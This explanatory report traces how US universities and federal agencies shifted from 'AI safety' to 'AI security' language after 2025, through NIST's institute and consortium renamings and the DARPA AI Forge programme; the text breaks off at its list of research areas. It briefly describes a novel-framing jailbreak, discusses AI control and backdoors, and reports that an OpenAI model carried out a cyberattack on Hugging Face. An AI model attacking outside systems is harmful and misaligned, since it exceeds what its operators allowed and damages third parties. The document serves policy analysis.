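# From "AI safety" to "AI security" in US universities after the 2025 policy shift

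## AI safety, AI security and the two changes of name

AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing harm. AI security is research on threats from hostile actors. It covers protecting AI systems from attack and, in a wider use of the term, defending a country against threats that AI makes possible. The two fields share people, methods and problems. In 2025 the choice between the terms became a matter of US federal policy, when the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI institute and made competitiveness and national security the priorities of its AI work.

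Many university groups that study whether AI systems are robust and trustworthy first began calling their work "AI safety" mostly between 2022 and 2024. The second change of name began in 2025, when government, and possibly universities, started replacing "safety" with "security", "reliability" or "standards". How these groups behaved after "safety" lost its federal backing is some of the best evidence of whether they had thought they were doing safety research or had adopted the term because it was current.

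Using that evidence requires distinguishing a group's label, which is what it calls its work, from its topic, which is what it studies, because either can change without the other. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order defined the new term as the same technologies that federal law already covers under the old one, so only the label changed. Changes in label and topic are seldom this easy to separate in university cases.

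### Safety and security in engineering

Engineers usually distinguish safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with intended harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) bases formal definitions on this distinction and illustrates it with a message sent over a network. Alice attaches a checksum to her message, a short number computed from the text with a public formula. Bob runs the same formula on the text he receives and compares the results. If static has garbled the text, the numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob will know.

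An eavesdropper on the line, Eve, can rewrite the message, run the public formula on her version and send it to Bob with the result. Bob's check will pass. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, a number that depends on both the text and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Bob's loss is the same whether static or Eve changes the message, since he acts on a false message either way, but the public formula protects him only against static.

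Self-driving cars show the same contrast in AI. A car that fails to recognise a stop sign because the sign is tilted or half hidden has a safety problem, while one that a stranger can take over remotely has a security problem, even if it drives perfectly in ordinary traffic. A system can also be secure but unsafe. Lin and colleagues mention a medical system that protects its data well but still harms patients through biases in its design.

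Few people dispute what "security" means here, but "safety" has a looser meaning. When Britain and the United States began to recast AI safety as a security issue in February 2025, the experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that security meant protecting models from hacks, data breaches and tampering, but they disagreed about safety. Some meant only that a system works reliably, while others included biased decisions, deepfakes and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives the broadest and simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as part of the field. It also argues that AI safety researchers and governance bodies use a narrower definition in practice. The distinction also depends on language. Chinese computer scientists have long used one word, *anquan*,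 for both ideas, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (赵, 2026) calls for an end to this practice.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot break its rules, show why safety and security are hard to separate. Suppose a user gets instructions for a weapon by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Judged by its cause, this is a security matter, because the user wants the chatbot to misbehave and will try another wording if the first one fails. A defence that the developer has tested only on ordinary users will therefore fail. But the effect looks like a safety matter. The user has stolen no data and broken into no computer, and may well be a paying customer typing into the normal text box. The training that should have stopped the model from giving dangerous help has failed, and the likely victim is a third party. Lin and colleagues class the deliberate bypassing of a model's filters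 as a security failure, but they also describe an over-trusting model as a safety weakness that attackers exploit.

Both "AI safety" and "AI security" were in use for this work in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), published in July, treats AI security as an emerging field and gives it 18 priority areas. A month later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed adversarial robustness, a system's ability to behave correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail, as a safety problem. It cited a competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. A researcher who studies jailbreaks can therefore use either term on a grant application without misleading anyone, but "security" would be misleading for research on how a system might come to pursue goals that its designers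 never intended. Because some topics are easier to relabel than others, the topic matters when interpreting what universities did.

### How robustness researchers came to say "safety"

Research on adversarial robustness started in computer security. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date it to 2004, when studies of spam filtering showed that a spammer could fool a simple filter by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues sorted such attacks into those that corrupt a system's training data and those that disguise an input once the system is running. AISec, a workshop series on AI and security, had reached its tenth edition by 2017. Most machine-learning researchers began to notice the subject only in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a deep neural network misidentify an image.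 Biggio and Roli, who had worked on the problem since well before then, complained that many of the newcomers were rediscovering known results.

Some of the newcomers also studied attacks that had no plausible attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) urged papers with a security purpose to build on the older literature and tie their attacks to at least one real system. In a footnote, Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, defended the tiny-change experiments as useful basic research. By the late 2010s, then, a sizeable body of work used the vocabulary of attack and defence but had only a loose connection to actual security. These researchers had less reason than spam-filter engineers to insist on the word "security".

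The term "AI safety" had a separate origin, in discussions of what a hypothetical superintelligent machine might do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applied it to everyday machine learning. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that route is faster, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. One of the paper's five problems, distributional shift, is a robustness problem. For example, a robot that learned to clean on factory floors might use chemicals that ruin an office. Deliberate attacks are not among the five. "Security" and "Abuse" get one line each near the end, in a list of related problems that also includes privacy and fairness. The paper therefore treats robustness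 to unfamiliar conditions as part of safety, and robustness to attack as a related subject.

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written that paper, helped to redraw the boundary five years later with Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, where Steinhardt now worked, and Nicholas Carlini of Google. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided "ML Safety" into robustness, monitoring, alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals people intend) and "systemic safety", which included the use of machine learning against cyberattacks. Robustness now covered adversaries as well as freak events such as the 2010 stock-market Flash Crash. The paper is an early and well-dated case of robustness researchers taking up the word "safety". Their agenda for adversarial robustness continued the field's existing work under a new heading. They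 asked for a wider range of attacks than tiny pixel changes, better training methods and mathematical guarantees.

Not everyone agreed that adversarial robustness counts as safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety, lists the standard arguments. People in favour said that robustness concerns worst cases and that the weakness persists even in highly evolved minds, as optical illusions in humans show. Opponents said that more capable models would fix the problem without special effort, or that malicious use is a distraction from the danger of AI itself. The paper concludes that these arguments settle little, and its tests support this to some extent, since older robustness benchmarks and newer jailbreak benchmarks gave different results although the verbal case for each was much the same. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by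 contrast, makes the relabeling look quite ordinary, because engineers who build safe systems have always wanted them to withstand attacks as well as accidents.

Funding followed in February 2023, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, opened a $20 million programme with two private philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million from its budget for potential risks from advanced AI. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), counted robustness, reliability under uncertainty and resilience to rare events as "notions of safety" and excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Applicants had to use the word "safety" themselves, because NSF would return any proposal without a separate section headed "Safety Plan".

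In October 2023 NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, for eleven projects. All the titles contain "safe" or "safety", but the work varies. The University of Wisconsin-Madison won its award for methods that detect data unlike anything in a system's training, a problem that machine-learning researchers had long studied as out-of-distribution detection. In a University of Virginia project on self-driving cars, the promised "adversarial scenarios" were rare but realistic traffic situations. The titles are good evidence that researchers would describe robustness work as safety when a funder asked them to, though they are a poor guide to what those researchers called it among themselves.

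In November 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and standards. NIST also invited outside organisations into a consortium to advise it. *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024) reports that more than 600 showed interest and NIST chose about 200. Government Technology's *National AI Safety Institute Consortium Takes Shape* names Carnegie Mellon University among the members. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announced its own membership in *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, and UNC Charlotte published a notice under an almost identical headline ending in "Dedicated to AI Saftey" [sic]. Both texts share a long sentence nearly word for word, evidently from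 a common template. Such press releases show that a university wanted to be associated with the institute, but hardly that its researchers had changed their minds about what they studied.

Chat models spread in the same years that sponsors changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) connects their spread to the growth of attack-and-defence work within safety research. Chat models would have drawn robustness researchers toward safety questions even if nobody had paid them to use the word "safety".

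### The events of 2025 and 2026

- January 2025: In his first week back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.
- February 2025: Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios reported.
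- 14 February 2025: Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and kept its initials.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a main role that looked "more or less the same" to the reporter of FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.
- July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan, which set federal AI priorities and gave NIST's consortium a part in developing a measurement science for AI.
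- April 2026: The White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.
- May 2026: CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models and "advance the state of AI security", in the words of NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
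- 29 May 2026: The AI Safety Institute Consortium, by now more than 280 organisations, became the NIST AI Consortium, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.
- June 2026: The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, Transformer reported.
- July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and a sponsor of the bill to write CAISI into law cited the attack at a House hearing, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.
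- 21 July 2026: News broke that CAISI's director had resigned after three months, as reported by Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.
- Late September 2026: President Trump signed the order on "Super Intelligence", which he defended to reporters by calling "artificial" a "fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).
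- October 2026: He created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI.
- 8 November 2026: CAISI had by this date become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The autumn renamings replaced "artificial intelligence", not "safety", which the institute had dropped from its name more than a year earlier. The word lasted longer inside the institute. In July 2026 Transformer found that CAISI was testing advanced models much as it had under Biden, and described Paul Christiano, another co-author of the 2016 paper on accidents, as its head of AI safety.

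### Four explanations of the first relabeling

There are at least four ways to account for the first relabeling, and each leads to a different expectation about the second.

| Explanation | Labels after 2025 | Topics after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' word: groups took the term their funders favoured | Change to suit the new sponsors; "safety" returns when sponsors want it | Hold steady |
| Conviction: groups meant it | "Safety" stays, even at a cost | Hold steady |
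| Security all along: the work was always security research | Labs close to computer security switch easily; alignment groups do not | Hold steady |
| Steering: researchers fit their work to the word | Change | Topics that the new federal texts omit shrink |

The NSF awards and the consortium press releases support the explanation that research groups take the word from their sponsors. The timing counts against it, since Hendrycks and colleagues had put adversaries under "ML Safety" some seventeen months before NSF opened its programme. The explanation's boldest prediction is that "safety" will return when the political mood turns. Switching from "safety" to "security" after 2025 fits three of the four explanations, but a group that switches back when the mood turns looks very much like one that follows its funders. New federal money can also test the prediction about topics. AI Forge, which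 the defence research agency DARPA and NSF run with CAISI, will fund university work on adversarial robustness and on interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside. If sponsors supply only the word, much of the proposed work should resemble earlier research.

Keeping the name "AI safety" shows conviction only if a group risked something by keeping it. If a centre kept the term on its website through 2026 but gets its money from a philanthropy that likes the phrase, that is weak evidence. Groups that depended on federal grants and kept "safety" when they could easily have switched to a term such as "reliability" provide stronger evidence. Even then, a university might have kept the old name because changing it is a nuisance.

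The history from 2004 supports the claim that robustness was security research all along. The claim also gives the sharpest comparison, because it implies that a spam-and-malware laboratory should change its label with little difficulty and an alignment laboratory with a lot. But it doesn't fully explain the first relabeling. NSF's programme excluded work on adversaries, so researchers at Wisconsin, Virginia and elsewhere won its "safety" grants for work on unfamiliar inputs, control and verification. "Security" would be a new label for them.

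Steering is the explanation that matters most for the research itself, and its effects would be the slowest to appear. Bias is the obvious topic to watch. Axios reported in February 2025 that a narrower idea of safety might leave it out, although NIST's renamed consortium still had a task group on bias in May 2026. Any change would be slow because NSF's safety awards ran for up to three or four years, so projects from the first round could continue into 2026 or 2027 with "safety" in their titles, whatever the federal government preferred. Unchanged topics in 2026, or an unchanged label on a paper from one of those projects, may only mean that the old grants had not yet run out.

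The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face complicates all four. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's computers, which was an intrusion for Hugging Face and an accident for OpenAI. The lawmaker who cited the attack called it a loss of control. Like a jailbreak, it fits both "safety" and "security", so a group that changed its label afterwards may have been responding to the attack and not to a funder.

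## What the government's documents dropped, kept and added

All four explanations of the relabeling assume that Washington asked researchers for something different after January 2025. The official texts are the best evidence of whether it did, and NIST's are unusually easy to compare because the agency reused many of its 2023 sentences, changing only a few words in each. The comparison can show what officials asked for, but not what researchers then did. It isn't always a good guide to what officials did either, since, according to Transformer, CAISI's testing had changed far less by 2026 than the government's vocabulary.

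NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) is the baseline for this comparison. In this Federal Register notice, NIST invited universities, companies and non-profit groups to join the body advising AISI. NIST tied the project to President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and to its own AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. It proposed a "new measurement science" that would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". Members would offer expertise in at least one of 17 areas, including AI safety, AI fairness, interpretability and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

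Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and data with an outside partner but cannot pay it. A university that refused NIST's later terms therefore risked losing its seat in the consortium but not, at least directly, a grant.

### The executive orders and the Paris speech

According to The National, the Republican Party's platform for the 2024 election promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which the party accused of hindering innovation and imposing "radical left-wing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". AISI and its consortium survived when Trump revoked the order, but they no longer had the text that had set their priorities.

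Trump signed the replacement, Executive Order 14179, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, he ordered a review of all existing AI policies so that officials could remove those that hindered innovation, and gave them 180 days to write a plan for American leadership. The order also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That phrase concerns what AI systems tell their users and has little to do with research on whether systems withstand attack or cope with unfamiliar conditions.

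Vice President Vance was blunter about the word "safety". Besides his remark about "hand-wringing" at the Paris summit in February, he called for less regulation of AI, Fortune (2025) reported, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration supporting responsible AI development. AISI staff were not included in the meeting, according to Biometric Update. Members of the consortium received new contract terms within a few weeks of the speech.

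Other signals from the same period were harder to interpret. At his confirmation hearing in late January, Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI. Within weeks, AISI had lost its director and NIST was reportedly preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. A university group choosing a name in February 2025 could tell that the administration disliked the word "safety", but not whether AISI would still exist by the summer.

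### The agreement of March 2025

In early March 2025 NIST sent the members of the consortium an updated agreement. WIRED broke the story, and Smith (2025) relayed its main points in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The party's platform had used the phrase "human flourishing" about eight months before it appeared in this research agreement, which NIST asked universities to accept.

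Accounts differ on how far the change went. According to Smith, NIST struck three entries from a list of skills, which covers what a member can offer. Biometric Update reported a broader change, an instruction to partner scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, which govern what a member works on. Smith's account fits the 2023 text better, since all three terms appear among its 17 areas. Biometric Update also reported a change that went beyond vocabulary. The earlier agreement had strongly encouraged technical work on discriminatory behaviour in AI models, particularly over gender, race, age and economic inequality, and the new one put "ideological bias" in its place.

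Smith, who directs the Responsible AI Initiative at Berkeley's AI research laboratory, does the kind of work whose heading the government's documents dropped. She and her colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. When users wrote in varieties other than standard American or British English, the model's responses showed 9% lower comprehension and 25% more demeaning content. It is unclear whether such a result counts as evidence of "ideological bias". Smith objects that the phrase describes a measurable fault in a product as a political opinion.

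The March agreement changed much less for robustness researchers than for fairness researchers, who were no longer invited to study their topic. "AI red teaming" and "test, evaluation, validation and verification" were also on the 2023 list, and neither Smith nor Biometric Update reported that NIST had removed them. A group that tests models by attacking them could drop the word "safety" and describe the same experiments under either heading.

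How members responded is almost impossible to trace. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The agreement covered only members' work with NIST, so a university laboratory could sign it and continue studying fairness with other funding.

### From AISI to CAISI

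In August 2024, NIST (2024) described AISI's purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced AI. AISI was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines that would speed up "safe AI innovation" in the United States and abroad.

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced AISI's replacement in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June 2025. The word "safety" appears there only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and two sentences later promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". He apparently accepted national security as a standard but objected to how the Biden administration had used it.

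The statement gave CAISI six tasks, some of which have a counterpart in what NIST had asked of AISI or its consortium.

- CAISI writes guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems" and helps industry to develop voluntary standards. AISI also wrote guidelines, and in 2023 NIST wanted the consortium's to help developers build AI in "safe, secure, and trustworthy ways".
- CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In 2023 NIST had wanted guidance on evaluating any capability that "could potentially cause harm".
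- CAISI assesses American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. Neither the 2023 notice nor the 2024 description contains anything similar.
- CAISI looks for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI, including backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave on cue. The nearest task in 2023 was guidance for developers on building their own generative systems securely.
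- CAISI works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods of evaluation.
- CAISI represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and works for US "dominance" of international standards. AISI's international aim had been safe innovation around the world.

The government kept testing but narrowed what to test for. Research on whether a jailbreak can extract instructions for a chemical weapon fits the second task exactly, while research on whether a model treats two groups of patients differently fits none of the tasks. Research on systems that come to pursue goals their designers never intended is the hardest to place. The phrase "demonstrable risks" favours dangers that a test can already show, and "covert, malicious behavior", which is close to what some alignment researchers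 look for, appears only in the task on adversaries' systems. The methods for finding such behaviour are probably much the same whoever built the model, so an alignment researcher could still have argued for the work on that basis, though AISI would hardly have required such an argument.

Britain had made a similar change four months earlier. It had also declined to sign the Paris declaration, and when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, it said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation through AI, according to Fortune. Lutnick put "standards" and "innovation" in the American institute's new name, listed security only among its tasks and identified no abandoned topic. American researchers had to compare the June statement with the March agreement to infer that bias had been dropped.

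NIST didn't change the wording on all its pages at once. Two days after Lutnick's statement, it edited *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The edited page gives the consortium's goal as "effective and reliable AI systems", where an otherwise similar sentence in the November 2023 notice had "safe and trustworthy AI systems". The paragraph just above still promises a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". The date on the page records only the latest edit, so the new adjectives may be older than June. Anyone who counts words on government or university websites will probably find other pages that mix the old and new vocabularies.

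By March 2026 the emphasis had moved further. A slide that NIST (2026) prepared for an update on its AI work lists five focus areas for CAISI, starting with support for the adoption of AI throughout the American economy. The others are to encourage the use of American AI abroad, track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI and protect it from adversaries. Tests for dangerous capabilities do not appear in any of the headings, although CAISI agreed two months later to carry out such tests with three more developers. A slide has room for only a few words, and these seem to have been chosen for some purpose other than listing CAISI's duties.

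### The AI Action Plan

America's AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January 2025, appeared in July. Under the plan, NIST was to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's slides of March 2026. NIST had built the consortium on the same framework in 2023.

The list of deletions does not include "safety" or any topic that a robustness group would consider its own. It covers matters on which the two American parties openly disagree. Although the White House had abandoned the word "safety", its plan also called for research on interpretability, robustness and AI control, which is some of the work that people in the field most associate with the word. That call led to AI Forge. AI control means limiting the damage a system can do even if it does not behave as its developers intend.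 Because control research starts from the possibility that the system itself is the danger, it counts as safety research on almost any definition, including those that leave out hostile users.

If researchers fit their work to the wording of their federal sponsors' documents, work on misinformation, fairness and the environmental impact of AI should shrink first, while work on robustness and interpretability should hold steady or grow. A steady number of robustness papers after 2025 would therefore be poor evidence against this explanation, because the government never steered researchers away from robustness.

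The plan was roughly a document of policy suggestions, and FedScoop treats it as one. But when NIST announced the consortium's new form in 2026, it wrote that the plan had "mandated" the group's work on measurement.

### The consortium's new terms

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium and invited new members to join the existing 280 or more. It promised that the group would continue "some" of its earlier work while concentrating on measurement, innovation and adoption. By late July, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* used "much" instead of "some" to describe how much of that work would continue.

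NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, explained the expansion in a sentence that NIST had largely written in 2023. The original gave four reasons for expanding its measurement work: to manage the broad risks of AI, to help protect "the public and our planet", to reduce market uncertainties and to encourage "even more extraordinary" innovations. Burkhardt kept only the last reason, and the rest of his sentence is almost word for word the same. He also invited "technically capable" organisations, whereas NIST's original call had been open to those "interested in AI safety", in the words of NIST adviser Jacob Taylor.

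NIST changed the stated purpose of the measurement science twice. In 2023 it was to promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The notice of May 2026 shortened this to "the development and use of AI". The amended agreement has "innovative and secure development and use of AI", which brings back "secure" from the title of Biden's order but not "safe" or "trustworthy". In the May notice, NIST (2026) also replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14179 and the Action Plan as the authority for the work.

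Six task groups now do the work. One prepares early drafts of testing standards for the private bodies that write the final versions. Another develops tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, a third looks for gaps in the science of evaluation, and a fourth writes templates for documenting data and models. NIST also restarted the consortium's earlier group on chemical and biological security. The 2023 notice would have covered all of this work.

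The sixth group is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, so reporters reasonably listed bias among the consortium's remaining subjects. But the problems that NIST assigned to it are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack, and they don't include discrimination. The group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. "Misinformation" here presumably refers more to false statements that might mislead an analyst than to the spread of falsehoods among the public. If so, the consortium kept two words that the administration disliked and applied them to other topics, whereas a robustness group that renames its work continues the same work under a different name.

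The table lists the changes in all the US executive-branch texts. For the skills expected of members, it uses the list on NIST's application page, which the agency last edited on 20 October 2026. That list cannot prove what NIST wanted in May. "Super Intelligence" has also replaced "AI" throughout it, because of the September order that MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* describes.

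| Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe and trustworthy" AI and its "responsible use" as the consortium's purpose | A "new measurement science" with "proven, scalable, and interoperable" techniques | "Innovative and secure" development and use |
| Managing AI's broad risks, protecting the public and the planet, reducing market uncertainty | Encouraging "extraordinary" innovations | Adoption of AI and promotion of American systems |
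| Expected skills: AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness (all March 2025); trustworthy AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming, socio-technical methods (all by October 2026) | Expected skills: data documentation, metrology, governance, system design, deployment, testing, interpretability, workforce skills, psychometrics, economic analysis | Expected skill: security vulnerabilities |
| Work on discrimination by gender, race, age or economic inequality | A task group with "bias" in its name | Reducing "ideological bias" (March 2025); reliable models for intelligence analysts |
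| Advancing "the science of AI safety" as the institute's mission | Guidelines, evaluations, voluntary cooperation with developers | Assessing adversaries' AI, tracking competition, opposing foreign regulation |
| References to misinformation, diversity and climate change in the risk framework (ordered July 2025) | The framework itself | A call for research on interpretability, control and robustness |

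By October 2026 the government had dropped seven of the 17 skills, kept ten and added one. Interpretability stayed on the list throughout. Replacing "red teaming" with "security vulnerabilities" changed little more than the label, since red-teaming is one of the main ways to find vulnerabilities. Dropping "socio-technical methodologies" was a more substantive change, because nothing on the new list covers research on how AI systems interact with the institutions and people around them.

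In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent" and provide a hub for building a measurement science. The October page keeps the sentence about the hub but also drops "open and transparent," and NIST now promises a complete list of activities only to members. The new wording is arguably more accurate, given how little NIST published about the consortium in its first two years.

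#### What members may say

Existing members did not have to reapply. NIST's announcement said they must sign an amendment to their agreements, while the Federal Register notice said only that NIST "may" ask them to. By July, NIST had sent draft amendments to every original member with an active agreement.

The amendment forbids members to say more in public than a short statement supplied by NIST, which includes the phrase about "innovative and secure" AI. They may also repost NIST's own announcements. Members must send NIST drafts of outside articles, such as op-eds, for clearance. This rule presumably applies only to articles about the consortium, but NIST's wording is broader.

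These terms make a university's membership announcement weaker evidence of how its researchers describe themselves. Illinois and UNC Charlotte chose to use a shared template for their announcements, but a university that announces its membership under the amended agreement has no such choice. If its notice contains "secure" and lacks "safe", that reflects only NIST's vocabulary. A university's silence is just as hard to interpret.

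The new terms are also unlikely to have changed anyone's research by the summer of 2026, because NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" only in August, which suggests that little had been happening before then. Some of the 2023 programme may return when they resume. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a brief commercial digest of the May notice, lists privacy engineering and the authentication of digital content among the new focus areas. NIST had asked for work on both in 2023. The digest also mentions separate groups for national-security research, with extra security requirements. If the digest is right, these groups would be new.

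### The House bill

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write CAISI into law. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The change would keep the initials, as Britain did, and put "security" in the American name for the first time.

The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed to authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, at least twice what Congress had provided for 2026. He called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also supported a higher figure.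 Both men had accepted the end of the "safety" institute but wanted its successor to be larger.

Republicans outside the executive branch could evidently still use the older vocabulary. At the same meeting, Obernolte told the committee that another of his bills, on shared computing resources for researchers, would help them develop "safe and trustworthy AI", the phrase that NIST had removed from the consortium's purpose. The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none. It also approved a bill to have NSF support the training of people who can build trustworthy AI systems. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan were drafting a wider AI law that would override many state laws and include provisions on the safety of frontier models, the most capable systems.

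## What federal funders asked universities to study

A university group would lose little by leaving NIST's consortium, but grants are harder to give up because they pay for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and computing time. Researchers who need grants read calls for proposals closely before deciding how to describe their work. If the federal government changed what universities study after January 2025, it most likely did so through those calls.

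AI Forge, a DARPA-led programme that the White House called for in the AI Action Plan, is the most direct example of the shift. It funds work that many people in the field would have called AI safety in 2023, but DARPA and NSF describe that work as national security research.

### How AI Forge chooses projects

The organisers first consulted the people they expected to use the results. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies attended a workshop and agreed on a list of problems. DARPA published the list in June in *AI Forge*, a 16-page report that names companies and government bodies among the participants, but no universities. DARPA argues that industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no quick profit.

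On 1 June, DARPA asked universities what they could contribute. Its formal request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes several awards a year, worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects lasting up to a year. Each university could send one response of at most eight pages, authorised by its provost, vice president for research or someone of equal rank. DARPA would not read responses from individual professors. It asked universities to rank the three research areas by interest, describe their ties to defence contractors and state whether they could support classified research.

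In *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, the University of Colorado Boulder's research office gave faculty until 16 June to describe their achievements in 250 words or fewer, and warned that it might not use what they sent. The campus's answer is evidence of how the research office presents the campus to the Defense Department, but poor evidence of what any laboratory there calls its own work.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took the number as proof of an "urgent, nationwide demand". *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, lists 129 participating institutions. They include MIT, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as West Point, Texas Southern University and the University of North Georgia, but not Stanford or Princeton. Fifteen institutions shared NSF's first safety awards in 2023, and 12 of them are on the AI Forge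 list, counting the University of Nebraska system as its Lincoln campus. We would expect an overlap this large if the sponsors'-word explanation were correct. But a list this long would probably include most of those universities anyway, and responding did not commit an institution to anything.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit organisation, runs the competition. Teams submit five-page abstracts, and a Governing Council invites some teams to a pitch day. The winners sign subcontracts with Riverside Research, work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council. Each university may enter one abstract per cycle, on one problem. If a campus sends several, the reviewers read only the first that meets the rules. At a university with a dozen relevant laboratories, much of the competition therefore happens before DARPA sees anything, and the number of abstracts will not show how many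 groups wanted the money.

For the first cycle, the organisers capped budgets at $1.5 million, including overhead but not computing. The cap was half the upper figure that DARPA had mentioned in June. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, and every foreign participant needs a separate written justification. These rules give some laboratories a reason not to apply that is unrelated to military sponsors or the word "safety". Many professors and students in American computer science are foreign nationals, so a group that did not apply may have had no eligible leader.

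The first cycle had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the platform listed no active projects or published results. In the autumn, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gave 23 October as the date for the next schedule. AI Forge had therefore shown what its sponsors wanted, but it did not yet have funded projects to compare with their researchers' earlier papers.

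### Three areas and fifteen challenges

DARPA divided the work into interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, with five "challenges" in each.

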